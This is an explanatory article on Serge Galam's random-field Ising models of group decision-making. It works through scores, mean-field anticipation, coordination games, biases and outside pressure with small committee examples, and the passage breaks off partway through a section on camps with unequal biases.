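# Random-field Ising models of opinion: Serge Galam's account of group decisions, majority influence and consensus in finite populations

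## What is a random-field Ising model, and how can it describe opinions?

A random-field Ising model is a mathematical model of many units that can each take one of two states. Physicists devised it for magnets. Each unit responds to three influences: the units it is in contact with, a fixed bias of its own, and an outside force that is the same for every unit. If the units are people and the two states are yes and no, the model can describe a group forming an opinion. People lean towards the views of those they talk to, they have convictions of their own, and an authority or an event may press on everyone at once. The French physicist Serge Galam has used the model this way since 1991, at first with the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, to study when a group whose members influence one another will agree, and on which answer. Their work belongs to sociophysics, which applies the methods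 of statistical physics to social behaviour.

The model is deliberately thin. It contains no arguments and no evidence, and nothing in it makes one answer correct.

### A committee and its score

Suppose a committee of N people must answer yes or no to a proposal. Write cᵢ for the choice of person i, with cᵢ = +1 for yes and cᵢ = −1 for no. Physicists call such a two-valued quantity a spin. The sum of the choices is the collective choice, C. If four members of a committee of five say yes and one says no, then C = 4 − 1 = 3, and the average choice, C/N, is 0.6. N people can produce 2ᴺ lists of answers but only N + 1 values of C, because many lists have the same sum. Galam's *Rational Group Decision Making* (1997) mistakenly gives 2ᴺ as the number of collective choices.

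Most real decisions offer more than two options, but Galam argues that many of them can be approximated as a choice between two. Many other decisions are binary from the start. In *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2012) lists voting in a referendum, buying a product, joining a strike and trusting a credit rating.

When members answer in isolation and are equally likely to say yes or no, C is zero on average, but chance typically moves it about √N away from zero. For 100 people, the collective choice C is typically about 10 in either direction, and the average choice C/N is about 0.1. The 1997 paper gives 1/√N as the typical size of C, but this is the typical size of C/N, as *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond* (Galam, 2024) states.

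Members also influence each other when they talk. For any two people, the product cᵢcⱼ is +1 if they agree on either answer and −1 if they differ. The coupling, J, is how much two people in contact gain by agreeing. The pair contributes +J if their choices match and −J if they do not. Galam takes J to be positive and the same for every pair in contact. A negative J would reward disagreement. Bouchaud thinks this contrarian tendency is rarer in people but real, as when one person's purchase raises the price and puts off the next buyer.

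The number of contacts, n, is how many people each person talks to. In a small committee everyone talks to everyone, so n = N − 1. (Galam prints n = N for this case in 1997 and again in 2024, which would count each member as their own contact.) In a town or on a social network, n is far smaller than N.

Each person i also has a bias hᵢ, which is positive for a leaning towards yes, negative for a leaning towards no, and larger in magnitude the stronger the conviction. Galam traces these biases to culture, past experience, ethics and belief. A bias can be zero, and it need not be visible. *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences* (2026), a recent model of the same family, separates each person's public opinion from a hidden preference, which may be neutral. Outside pressure, H, pushes everyone equally towards one answer, as a known wish of the company's owner might.

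Adding these contributions gives a score for any list of answers the committee might return:

U = J Σ cᵢcⱼ + Σ hᵢcᵢ + H C

The first sum runs over pairs of people in contact, counting each pair once, and the second runs over all N people. The score is high when people agree with their contacts, follow their own biases and go along with the outside pressure. These conditions can conflict, and that conflict produces most of the model's interesting behavior. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond*, the second part of the series begun in 2024, Galam (2025) writes out this full score and identifies it with the random-field Ising model of physics.

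Galam's 1997 paper adds a postulate about how people choose: "Each individual favors the choice which minimizes its own conflict". Person i faces a balance of pulls equal to J times the sum of their contacts' choices, plus hᵢ, plus H. Choosing yes leaves person i in less conflict if this balance is positive, and choosing no does if it is negative. The terms of U that contain cᵢ add up to cᵢ times this balance, so whenever one person switches to the side their balance favours, the group score U rises by twice the size of the balance. This depends on influence being mutual. If one member swayed another more than the other way round, the group would in general have no single score that every such switch raised.

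### Three people, eight outcomes

For example, a committee might have three members who all talk to one another, with J = 1 and no outside pressure. Persons 1 and 2 lean towards yes, with biases of +1, while person 3, the dissenter, has a bias of −1. There are eight possible lists of answers.

| Persons 1, 2, 3 | C | From pairs | From biases | Score U | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
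| yes, yes, yes | +3 | +3 | +1 | 4 | nobody |
| yes, yes, no | +1 | −1 | +3 | 2 | person 3 |
| yes, no, yes | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | persons 2 and 3 |
| no, yes, yes | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | persons 1 and 3 |
| yes, no, no | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | persons 1 and 2 |
| no, yes, no | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | persons 1 and 2 |
| no, no, yes | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | all three |
| no, no, no | −3 | +3 | −1 | 2 | nobody |

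The state with the highest score is a unanimous yes. Before discussion, each person would follow their own bias, so persons 1 and 2 would choose yes and person 3 would choose no. The two colleagues then pull person 3 towards yes with a combined strength of 2, which outweighs person 3's bias of 1 towards no, and person 3 switches to yes. Person 3 would have stayed at no only if that bias had been stronger than 2.

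In the last row, all three say no although two of them lean towards yes. Nobody switches, because person 1 or person 2 would have to do so alone against a pull of 2. This is a stable state, meaning that no single person gains by switching, but it does not have the highest score. So the postulate about individuals guarantees only that the group stops in a stable state, not that it reaches the highest score.

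The committee's final vote can depend on who reconsiders first, even if the members' initial votes and their bias toward the proposal are the same. For example, the three members might start with yes, no, no and a bias of +1. If person 1 reconsiders first, the two no votes outweigh the bias and the committee ends at a unanimous no. If person 2 reconsiders first, the other two votes cancel and the bias decides for yes. Person 3 then follows, and the committee ends at a unanimous yes.

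Outside pressure adds H times C to each score in the table. An H of −0.5, half the strength of each person's bias, lowers the score of the unanimous yes to 2.5 and raises that of the unanimous no to 3.5, making the unanimous no the best state. A committee that had already settled on yes would still stay there, because person 3, the least committed to it, still has a balance of +0.5.

### What is random, and what is not

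The word "random" in the model's name refers to the biases, which differ from person to person in a way that the modeller does not control. A simulation usually draws them at random once, and they then stay fixed. If person 3 leans towards no at the start of the meeting, they lean just as strongly towards no at the end. Physicists call such fixed disorder "quenched". A person whose bias is strong enough to outweigh everything else never changes their choice and is called inflexible. In simulations from 2025, Galam put people on a grid with J = 1 and at most four neighbours each, and gave some of them biases of strength 5, which the neighbours could never overcome.

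The other kind of randomness, which is fresh at every decision, is called temperature, T. At zero temperature people always follow their balance of pulls. Above zero they sometimes go against it, and they do so more often when the balance is weaker. Bouchaud uses the logit rule, which is standard in the study of choice and sets the probability of a yes at 1/(1 + e^(−b/T)), where b is the person's balance. Person 3, facing two colleagues who say yes, has a balance of +1 and so is certain to say yes at T = 0. The probability falls to 73 per cent at T = 1 and 56 per cent at T = 4.

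The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Bouchaud suggests that people may overlook or misread public information, or may simply be fickle. In his 1997 paper, Galam considers only zero temperature and calls anything above it "non-rational behavior". "Rational" in the paper's title therefore means only that people's choices are consistent with their own pulls, wherever those come from, not that the choices are well informed. The logit rule is partly a convenience. Bouchaud acknowledges that such rules may look arbitrary and that they appeal to modellers because they allow the use of ready-made results from statistical physics.

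### From magnets to people

The Ising model began as a model of magnets. Each atom in it behaves like a small magnet pointing up or down, and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. The German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model, and in 1925 his student Ernst Ising solved it for atoms in a straight line. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, Ising did not find the expected magnetism in that case, and the model proved useful later, in higher dimensions.

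Random fields came half a century later, in 1975, when Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma asked what happens to a uniformly magnetised material if a weak fixed field acts on every atom, pointing up at some sites and down at others. Physics Today (1986) illustrates their reasoning with a droplet of overturned spins. In a region where most of the local fields point down, the spins can lower their energy by turning down together, even though those at the droplet's edge then point the opposite way from their neighbours outside. The social counterpart is a neighbourhood of like-minded people who hold out together against the wider population.

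Galam's search for the state of highest agreement uses the same arithmetic as a physicist's search for the state of lowest energy, since the energy is −U. At zero temperature, a magnet loses energy until it has no more to lose. Above zero temperature, it minimises the free energy, which is the energy minus T times the entropy, and the entropy grows with the number of configurations that produce the same C. In the committee of three, C = +1 can come about in three ways and C = +3 in only one, so heat favours mixed results. People have no such energy to lose, so the claim that they reduce conflict with those around them is an assumption about psychology. Galam acknowledges this in the 1997 paper, where he leaves the justification aside and asks readers to judge the postulate by its results.

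The opinion model differs from the physics in two more ways that matter for small groups. A lump of iron contains so many atoms that the details of any one sample average out, whereas a committee's decision can depend on who sits on it. Physicists usually let the random fields average to zero, while Galam allows a group's biases to lean one way overall.

### The mean-field treatment

In a large population where each person talks to only a few others, working out U for every list of answers is impractical, since even 30 people have more than a billion possible lists. The usual alternative is a mean-field treatment, in which each person responds to the average choice of the whole group instead of to particular contacts. Galam's version replaces each contact's choice, cⱼ, with (C − cᵢ)/(N − 1), the average choice of everyone except person i.

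If everyone talks to everyone, the replacement changes nothing, because each person's contacts are the rest of the group. The committee of three therefore gives the same result in both versions. But in a sparse network, someone whose four contacts all say no, in a population that mostly says yes, is pulled towards no in the original model and towards yes in the mean-field version. The mean-field calculation therefore leaves out pockets of local dissent.

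For magnets, assuming that each member responds to the average of the whole group is an approximation, and Galam acknowledges in 2024 that it gives the right general picture but inaccurate numbers. For people, he interprets the average as anticipation, meaning that members sense where the group is heading and respond to that. Bouchaud argues more concretely that people don't have to consult the whole population if its average opinion is public, as it is with book sales or opinion polls. Some countries ban polls just before elections because voters may respond to them. Both defences require people to know the average, so they suit a published poll better than a set of private conversations. Following a published average is also different from following friends.

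### The papers

Bouchaud credits the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich with first comparing opinions to magnets, in 1971. Galam's work on the subject began with *Sociophysics* (Galam, Gefen and Shapir, 1982), which models a plant whose workers either work or strike, with pay as the outside pressure. The workers are identical, so the model has coupling, pressure and temperature but no random fields. Galam and Moscovici (1991) added individual biases in *Towards a theory of collective phenomena*, a response to experiments in which discussion had made groups more extreme. They argued that this effect grows with interaction and, past a threshold, shrinks as the members differ more. The 1997 paper simplified the model by setting the temperature to zero, and Galam and Zucker (2000), in *From individual choice to group decision-making*, added numerical experiments. Galam then worked largely on other models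 for many years, including one in which small discussion groups adopt the view of their majority. The two-part series of 2024 and 2025 returned to the zero-temperature version with simulations of people on a grid. Other researchers now use the same vocabulary. Achitouv and Chavalarias (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, interpret the field as intrinsic bias and the coupling as social influence in a year of Twitter debate about climate.

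Galam (2008) adopted the notation of physics in *Sociophysics*, a review of the work up to then. The later series changed the notation again.

| Quantity | Symbol | 1991 and 1997 | 2008 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of person i | cᵢ | cᵢ | Sᵢ | cᵢ |
| Average choice | C/N | C/N | M | c |
| Coupling | J | I | J | J |
| Contacts | n | e (1991), n (1997) | not given | k |
| Bias of person i | hᵢ | Sᵢ | Hᵢ | Pᵢ |
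| Outside pressure | H | S | H | P |
| Temperature | T | D (1991), zero (1997) | T | zero |
| Score | U | G (1997) | minus the energy | U |

The symbol Sᵢ is easy to misread because it stands for a person's bias in 1997 and a person's choice in 2008. Galam's 1997 name for the score G, the "internal conflict function", is also misleading, because a high G means little conflict and the group maximises it.

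### "Polarization" and "consensus"

"Polarization" has two meanings in this literature. In the 1997 paper a group polarizes when most of its members move in one direction, and "extreme polarization" is unanimity, C = +N or C = −N. Most current writing uses the word in nearly the opposite sense. *What is Polarization?* identifies polarization by distinct sub-populations with a depleted middle ground between them, and Physics World's *The laws of division* treats consensus as the opposite of polarization. A committee that votes ten to nil is therefore as polarized as possible in the older sense but not polarized at all in the newer one. Galam's recent papers use both senses. In the 2024 work, polarization means that separate circles of people have each become unanimous, some on yes and others on no, which is close to the ordinary sense. In the 2025 work, the word also covers a whole population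 that lines up behind one answer.

"Consensus" also changes meaning. The 2008 review defines polarization as a consensus on an opinion away from the centre, usually an extreme one, but a few paragraphs later uses "consensus" only for the moderate outcome, C = 0. "Unanimity" is a less ambiguous name for the first, and "compromise" for the second.

Galam calls C = 0 a compromise, although it means that half the group says yes and half says no, which most people now call polarization. He gets from the split to a compromise by adding a step in the 1997 paper, in which every member adopts the average, C/N, as a new position once the choices have settled. This step does not follow from the score U, so someone could accept the score, reject the step, and conclude that the group is still divided.

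## Why does a group of unbiased people end up unanimous?

Suppose that nobody in a group leans either way and that nobody outside it applies any pressure. Every bias hᵢ is zero, H is zero, and only the first term of the score remains:

U = J Σ cᵢcⱼ

Galam calls unbiased people symmetrical because both answers are equally useful to them and no objective evidence could rank one above the other. If a hundred of them answer without talking, they might split 55 to 45. Galam finds that once they talk, all hundred choose the same answer because they prefer to agree, even though they still have no preference about which answer it is.

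### How the votes move

In 1997 Galam argued from his postulate of minimum conflict that a group of unbiased people ends up unanimous. One person picks an answer at random and sticks to it. That person's contacts adopt the same answer to avoid conflict, their contacts do the same, and so on until everyone shares it. Galam concedes that in real life the process starts from several people at once. He writes that the group then "succeeds somehow" in settling on one of the initial choices.

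If everyone talks to everyone, only a unanimous group is stable. Take any divided group in which yes has at least as many votes as no, so that C, the sum of all choices, is zero or more. For a person who says no, the other members' choices add up to C + 1, because the sum no longer includes that person's own −1. Their balance of pulls is J(C + 1), which is positive, so they switch to yes. Each switch widens the lead and strengthens the pull on whoever still says no, until everyone says yes. The same holds with yes and no exchanged.

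Members are least comfortable when the group is evenly split. In a committee of four divided two against two, each member has one ally and two opponents, so all four would like to change sides. Once one does, the count is three to one, and the person left alone follows. If all four changed sides at once, they would only trade places, and would keep doing so for as long as they moved together. The argument therefore holds only if people change their minds one at a time.

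The unanimity result also assumes that changing one's mind carries no penalty. Galam points out that people differ from magnetic spins in this respect, since someone who has made a choice faces a penalty for reversing it, small for the colour of a coffee machine and large for a field of study. The score U includes no such penalty. The first member to leave an even split gains 2J, going from −J to +J, so a penalty above 2J would keep the committee split two against two indefinitely.

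### The anticipation step

In larger groups most people talk to only a few others, and the argument for the committee no longer applies. Galam deals with them through the mean-field treatment, which he interprets as anticipation. The derivation starts by rewriting the score person by person. Each of the N people has n contacts, and going through everyone's contacts counts each pair twice, so a factor of one half appears:

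U = (J/2) Σᵢ cᵢ × (sum of the choices of i's n contacts)

The mean-field replacement then puts the average of everyone else in place of each contact's choice:

cⱼ → (C − cᵢ)/(N − 1)

All n contacts then contribute the same amount, and the score becomes

U = (J/2) Σᵢ cᵢ × n(C − cᵢ)/(N − 1) = [nJ/(2(N − 1))] × (C Σ cᵢ − Σ cᵢ²)

The sum of the choices is C by definition. Each cᵢ² equals 1, whichever answer person i gives, so the last sum is N. This leaves

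U = γC²/N − γ, with γ = nJN/(2(N − 1))

The constant γ depends on the size of the group, the number of contacts and the coupling, but not on anybody's answer. U therefore rises with C², which cannot exceed N², and it is largest at C = +N and C = −N. Its value there is γ(N − 1), or nJN/2, which is J for each of the nN/2 pairs in contact. (In 2024 Galam prints the constant as δ in some lines and γ in another.)

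For a committee of five with J = 1 and n = 4, γ is 2.5 and the scores are as follows.

| Votes | C | U |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | ±5 | 10 |
| 4 to 1 | ±3 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | ±1 | −2 |

A single dissenter lowers the group's score from 10 to 2. If five people choose by tossing coins, their score averages zero, because C² averages N.

Galam interprets γC/N as a "group field", the pressure that the group puts on each member. The pull on person i is actually nJ(C − cᵢ)/(N − 1), about twice as large, because Galam's expression includes the factor of one half that corrected for counting each pair twice. The error doesn't matter for unbiased people, who respond only to the direction of the pull, but it affects how strong a bias must be to resist the group.

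The final formula is also exactly the score of a group in which everyone talks to everyone with a coupling of nJ/(N − 1). The anticipation step therefore treats a town of 10,000 people with ten contacts each as one large committee, in which each pair has about a thousandth of the original coupling. The score no longer depends on who talks to whom, so the argument for the committee applies again and unanimity follows.

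### Why the direction is arbitrary

If every yes became a no and every no a yes, each product cᵢcⱼ would stay the same, and so would U. Nothing in J, n or N favours either answer, yet each group settles on one, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. Over many such groups, half would finish at yes and half at no, so C would average zero, just as it does without discussion. But C² averages N when people answer alone and equals N² when they agree. For a hundred people, the typical distance from an even split grows from 10 to 100.

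In a committee, the first answers give one side a small lead by chance, and discussion enlarges that lead until everyone agrees. Once one side leads by two votes or more, each of its members has a majority of allies even without counting themselves, so they keep their position and the other side joins them. The direction, which Galam describes as random, is therefore random only to someone who has not seen the first show of hands. Galam compares the resulting group to a "super-person" who picks yes or no with equal probability, as an isolated individual would, though the members have given up that freedom. Even very weak outside pressure would make the choice no longer arbitrary.

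### What people have to know

Galam claims that what is an approximation in physics here "embodies the social mechanism of anticipation", which is a claim about what people know and think.

The derivation uses C both for the collective choice people expect and for the one they make. If we write Cᵉ for the expected choice, the score is proportional to CᵉC − N. For any positive Cᵉ, the score is highest when everyone says yes. People who expect yes to win narrowly therefore produce a unanimous yes, so they predict the winner correctly but underestimate the margin. Galam sets Cᵉ equal to C, which assumes that forecasts are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf explicitly require people to know the true average choice in equilibrium. Fernández del Río, Korutcheva and de la Rubia (2012) use the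 same condition in *Interdependent binary choices under social influence* and list it among the "drastic simplifications" of their model.

To become unanimous, unbiased people need to know only which side will win, not by how much. But they must all expect the same side to win. If half expect yes and half expect no, each half follows its own forecast and the group stays divided.

A committee gets this shared knowledge from a show of hands, but a scattered population cannot get it from conversation alone. Suppose the population divides 55 to 45 and each person judges the state of opinion from four contacts picked at random. The leading side will be ahead among those four about 39 per cent of the time, level 37 per cent of the time and behind 24 per cent of the time, so almost a quarter of the population would expect the wrong result. In larger populations the initial lead is usually a smaller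 share of the vote, and four contacts reveal even less.

The argument is also partly circular. In the 2024 version, Galam assumes that every person is aware of the symmetry breaking under way and so anticipates a collective choice. The calculation then shows the convergence that people were assumed to foresee. A committee doesn't need this assumption because direct contact is enough, but a sparse network does, and there most of the conclusion follows from the assumption. Galam acknowledges that the calculation doesn't show how the group reaches unanimity or how long it takes.

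### The model as a coordination game

Game theory can separate what individuals want from what the group achieves. *Ising model versus normal form game* (Galam and Walliser, 2009) maps a spin to a player, its direction to the player's action, and the negative of its energy to the player's payoff. For two unbiased people in contact, the payoffs are as follows, with person 1's first:

| | Person 2 says yes | Person 2 says no |
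|---|---|---|
| Person 1 says yes | J, J | −J, −J |
| Person 1 says no | −J, −J | J, J |

This game has two stable states, which game theorists call Nash equilibria: both players say yes, or both say no. Games in which the players need to match are called coordination games. In a larger group, each person plays the game with all their contacts at once and gives them all the same answer. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies the case where everyone plays with everyone else, which it calls the "Curie-Weiss game" after the corresponding model of a magnet.

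If players may randomise, another equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. When everybody else does so, yes and no have the same expected payoff, so a player cannot do better than tossing a coin too. This equilibrium corresponds to expecting C = 0. It is fragile, because the slightest visible lead gives everyone a reason to join the leading side.

Unbiased people can reach either of two unanimous equilibria. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) notes that players in standard game theory choose without access to one another's decisions. Two unbiased strangers therefore cannot know which answer to match on. Galam and Walliser describe two kinds of solution. Highly intelligent players may reason their way to an equilibrium at once, using a shared convention to pick among several. Players of limited rationality may instead adjust step by step, so that the starting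 point and the group's history determine which equilibrium they reach.

Galam's 1997 paper includes two ways for a group to reach agreement: people adjust to each other as an answer spreads from person to person, or they reason about what the group will decide. Reasoning alone cannot settle the choice in an unbiased group, because a forecast of yes and a forecast of no would each come true if everyone held it. Something else has to break the tie, such as a custom or a chair who speaks first.

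### In what sense the choice is rational

Galam's people are rational in that each takes the best action available, given what the others do or are expected to do. A committee member can meet this standard just by reacting to the latest count, but one who acts on a forecast of the others' choices must forecast correctly. Economists developed the same kind of model from the theory of individual choice. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) takes a standard model in which people choose between options with some randomness and adds a desire to conform with others. In the form that Fernández del Río and colleagues use, this desire is a penalty of (J/2)(cᵢ − cⱼ)² for each other person, which is zero if the two agree and 2J if they differ. Since cᵢ² and cⱼ² are both 1, the penalty equals J − Jcᵢcⱼ, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing Galam's Jcᵢcⱼ.

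The economists' version shows what happens to unanimity when choices are noisy. Suppose a large unbiased group follows the logit rule at temperature T, and everyone responds to the average choice. That average must then reproduce itself:

C/N = tanh[(nJ/2T) × C/N]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Blume and Durlauf give the equation in an equivalent form. If T is nJ/2 or higher, the only solution is C = 0 and the group stays divided. Below that temperature, two more solutions appear, one on each side of zero. About 93 per cent of the group give the same answer at T = nJ/3, and about 98 per cent at T = nJ/4. The share approaches 100 per cent as T approaches zero, which is the limit Galam's model describes. Exact unanimity requires people who never act against their balance of pulls, but a lopsided majority can persist with a fair amount of noise.

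C = 0 solves the equation at every temperature, but this does not mean that an even split is likely. Blume and Durlauf find that when people respond to others' actual choices instead of a forecast, evenly divided lists of answers are the least probable of all, and they become rarer as the noise falls.

### Where individual and group aims come apart

Galam concluded in 1997 that minimising each individual's conflict is the same as maximising the group score. This is true in an unbiased committee because when one person switches, U changes by exactly as much as that person's own payoff. A function with this property is called a potential. People who pursue their own payoffs therefore raise U, which has only two maxima in the committee, unanimous yes and unanimous no, and they are equally high.

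A potential can have many peaks of different heights. Blume and Durlauf explain that every peak is a Nash equilibrium. Only the highest peak is the best state, so *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* treats the best state as a refinement of Nash equilibrium, a stricter standard that some equilibria fail.

Sparse contacts are enough to create a lower peak, even if nobody has a bias. For example, two departments might have four people each, with everyone talking to their three colleagues and to one friend in the other department, so n = 4 for all eight. One department says yes and the other says no. Each person agrees with three contacts and disagrees with one, which leaves a balance of 2J in favour of staying put, so nobody switches. Twelve pairs agree and four differ, giving a score of 8J, whereas unanimity would score 16J. Unanimity would also raise each person's payoff from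 2J to 4J.

To reach unanimity, the members of one department would all have to change sides together. The first to change would lose, the second would break even, and only the third and fourth would gain. Anticipation would end the deadlock, because C is zero and each person, leaving themselves out of the count, finds the other side one vote ahead. But the anticipation formula removes the lower peak by ignoring the departments, and it gives the divided state a score of about −2.3J when the true score is 8J. People on a grid who respond only to their neighbours can get stuck in a similar way.

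Galam and Walliser state that when influence is mutual, minimising the total energy is the same as minimising each player's energy. Mutual influence therefore gives the players a shared objective, but it doesn't ensure that they reach the best outcome. In their stag hunt example, two hunters get 7 each if they hunt a deer together. A hunter who goes after a rabbit gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the deer alone gets −1. The game has the same equilibria as an Ising model with J = 2 and a bias of 1 towards the deer for each hunter. In that model, hunting the deer together is the best state, with U = 4. Hunting rabbits is also stable, with U = 0, because a hunter who switched to the deer alone would drop from 1 to −1.

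A little noise can in principle move a group off a lower peak. Blume and Durlauf show that, in the very long run, a group that follows the logit rule with little noise spends most of its time at the highest peak. But Bouchaud calculates that, for a large population that responds to its own average, the wait to reach that peak grows exponentially with the number of people, so the population "has no chance of ever getting there on its own".

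If influence is not mutual, there may be no common score that rises whenever someone switches to the choice they prefer. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. An Ising model of this game has a coupling of +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, like a person who copies a colleague's clothes while the colleague tries to look different. One of the two always wants to switch, so no stable state exists. A common score would contain only the average of the two couplings, which is zero, so it would not reflect these switches.

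*Asymmetric games on networks* (2024) gives the exact condition for a potential to exist in a family of two-option games: everyone must gain equally from agreement, though their preferences between the options can differ by any amount. This condition is easily broken. Blume and Durlauf consider three people in a row who each respond to the average of their contacts instead of the sum. The person in the middle then gives each neighbour half the weight that the neighbour gives in return, so there is no longer a potential. Unbiased people at zero temperature would behave the same under either rule, because halving a pull does not change its direction, but with biases or noise the choice of average or sum affects behaviour.

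Some conflicts between individual and group lie outside the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Galam and Walliser set it out, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. No choice of J and biases reproduces these payoffs up to a constant. In Galam's model of group decisions, people can hurt one another only by disagreeing, so Galam and Walliser had to add a term through which one player's action helps or harms the other directly, whether or not the two agree. They conclude that no common score can then produce the outcome, but a potential exists. The added term gives neither player a reason to switch, because each controls only their own action. With J = 0 and a bias of 1 towards defection for each player, the ordinary score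 U changes exactly as the switching player's payoff does, and it peaks when both defect. The highest score is therefore not the best result for the players, who would both gain from cooperating.

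## What changes when people have biases or face outside pressure?

A group of unbiased people has two best states, a unanimous yes and a unanimous no, with equal scores. Outside pressure makes one of them better than the other. Opposed biases can make a third result better than both, in which each camp keeps its own answer. Adding the biases and the pressure to the mean-field score gives the conditions for each result:

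U = γC²/N − γ + Σ hᵢcᵢ + HC, with γ = nJN/(2(N − 1))

Pressure and bias act on a person in the same way, and Galam and Walliser add them into a single quantity, hᵢ + H. A group whose biases average 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like a group whose biases average zero and which faces an outside pressure of 0.5. Sevinchan, Sarkanych and colleagues (2024), in *Collective decision-making with heterogeneous biases*, found a similar effect in a related model of 10,000 people, where a bias changes how much weight a person gives to the supporters of each side. Without biases, a sharp threshold of noise separated agreement from disagreement, but the threshold disappeared when some people had biases, 60 per cent of them towards yes. The group then behaved more like a magnet in an outside field.

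If people fall into camps whose members share the same bias, all members of a camp give the same answer in a stable state. If two members disagreed, the one saying no would hear more yes votes from the others than the one saying yes would. If the first were still content with no, the second would prefer no too and would switch. With two camps, this leaves four states to compare: everyone says yes, everyone says no, each camp follows its own bias, or each camp goes against it. The last always scores lower than the third because the votes are just as divided and nobody's bias is satisfied.

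### Uniform pressure

In an unbiased group of N people under a pressure H towards yes, a unanimous yes scores 2NH more than a unanimous no. For example, in a committee of ten who all talk to one another, with J = 1 and H = 0.1, the scores are 46 and 44. Galam concluded in 1997 that even extremely weak pressure fixes the direction of the group's choice, and repeated in 2025 that an infinitesimal pressure is enough.

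This result identifies the best state, but whether the group reaches it depends on when the pressure arrives. The 2025 calculation assumes that the pressure arrives before discussion starts, when nothing else influences unbiased people. They all follow it, however weak it is, so the discussion begins with everyone in agreement.

Suppose instead that the ten have already answered by tossing coins. Each person hears nine other answers of +1 or −1, which always add up to an odd number, so the others pull each person toward yes or no with a strength of at least 1. A pressure below 1 therefore changes nobody's decision. If all ten have already said no, the pull on each is −9, and only a pressure above 9 would move the first of them to yes.

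Weak pressure toward yes can also influence a group when everyone knows about it, because all the members then have the same reason to expect others to choose yes. But if they have just seen the group settle on no, they have a better reason to expect no.

### Two equal camps

Suppose half the group has a bias of +b and the other half −b, with no outside pressure. When the group is unanimous, the biases cancel and the score is γ(N − 1). When each camp follows its own bias, C is zero and the score is Nb − γ. Unanimity is therefore the best state if γ exceeds b, and compromise is best if b exceeds γ.

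More contacts or a stronger coupling raise γ and so favour unanimity, in which half the group acts against its own bias. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) cites Galam's model for the reverse effect, in which individual preferences allow opposite choices to coexist in a population that would otherwise have become unanimous.

For the committee of ten with J = 1, γ is 5, and the best state changes from unanimity to compromise at b = 5. Stability depends instead on what one person gains by switching alone. In a unanimous committee, a member of the losing camp has nine colleagues who all made the same choice, and keeps to that choice as long as b is below 9. In a committee split five to five, each member has four allies and five opponents. The net pull towards the other side is 1, so nobody switches if b is above 1.

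| Bias b | Score of unanimity | Score of compromise | Best state | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 | unanimity | unanimity |
| 2 | 45 | 15 | unanimity | both |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | tie | both |
| 8 | 45 | 75 | compromise | both |
| 10 | 45 | 95 | compromise | compromise |

When b is between 1 and 9, the starting point can therefore decide the result. With b = 2, members who start by following their own biases stay split five to five, although unanimity would score three times as much. With b = 8, a committee that starts out unanimous stays unanimous, although the split would score more.

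In a ten-person committee with b = 4, a small difference in the first vote can decide whether the members reach consensus or split evenly. Suppose all five members who lean yes vote yes, along with some of the five who lean no. If the first vote is eight to two, the last two switch to yes and the committee becomes unanimous. If it is six to four, the one person who voted against their bias goes back to no, and the committee splits evenly. At seven to three, the three who voted no would now rather vote yes, and the two who voted against their bias would rather go back to no, so the outcome depends on who reconsiders first.

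For any group in the mean-field treatment, unanimity is stable if b is below nJ, and compromise is stable if b is above nJ/(N − 1). The second limit approaches zero in a large group where n stays fixed. Guioth and Jack (2021), in *Dynamical phase transition in the activity-biased fully-connected random field Ising model*, obtained the corresponding results for a very large magnet. In their units γ is 1. Unanimity is best for b below 1 and stable for b up to 2, while compromise is stable at every strength of bias. (One sentence of the paper reverses the condition for the best state, but its equations are right.)

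The calculation also includes an outside field. If the field exerts a pressure H towards yes, a unanimous yes is the best state as long as b is below γ + H. In the committee of ten with b = 8, this means a pressure above 3. But if the members are already split, they would not move until the pressure passed 7, because each no-leaning member has a bias of 8 towards no and feels a net pull of only 1 towards yes from colleagues.

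Real groups seldom consist of two camps with equally strong biases. Guioth and Jack also consider biases that follow a bell curve centred on zero. In a large group, the majority then shrinks gradually as the biases spread out, without the sudden change from unanimity to compromise. By their equation, about 97 per cent of people still give the same answer when the standard deviation of the biases equals γ. At 1.5γ about 73 per cent do, and at about 1.6γ the majority disappears. The group is never completely unanimous, because a few people always have biases too strong for the others to overcome.

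### The best state is not always the most satisfying one

The score U is not the sum of everyone's satisfaction, because it counts each pair once although agreement benefits both people in the pair. Without biases, the state with the highest U also has the greatest total satisfaction, but with biases the two states can differ. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) treats finding the state with the greatest total payoff and finding the state with the highest potential (here, the highest U) as separate problems.

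In the earlier committee of ten with b = 8, the compromise gives each person four allies, five opponents and a satisfied bias, for a payoff of 4 − 5 + 8 = 7 each and 70 in total. If everyone says yes, the five who lean that way get 9 + 8 = 17 each and the other five get 9 − 8 = 1 each, for a total of 90. The compromise has the higher U, by 75 to 45, but unanimity has the higher total satisfaction, shared very unequally. Unanimity keeps this advantage until b reaches 2γ, which is 10 here.

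U still matters when choices are slightly noisy, since *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) identifies the state with the highest potential as the preferred equilibrium under the logit rule. Given enough time, a committee with b = 8 would therefore drift towards the outcome with lower total satisfaction.

### Equal camps with unequal biases

Suppose that the camps are still equal in size but that one cares more. The yes camp has a bias of +b and the no camp a bias of −ab, where a lies between 0 and 1. The scores are:

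- everyone says yes: γ(N − 1) + (N/2)(1 − a)b
- everyone says no: γ(N − 1) − (N/2)(1 − a)b
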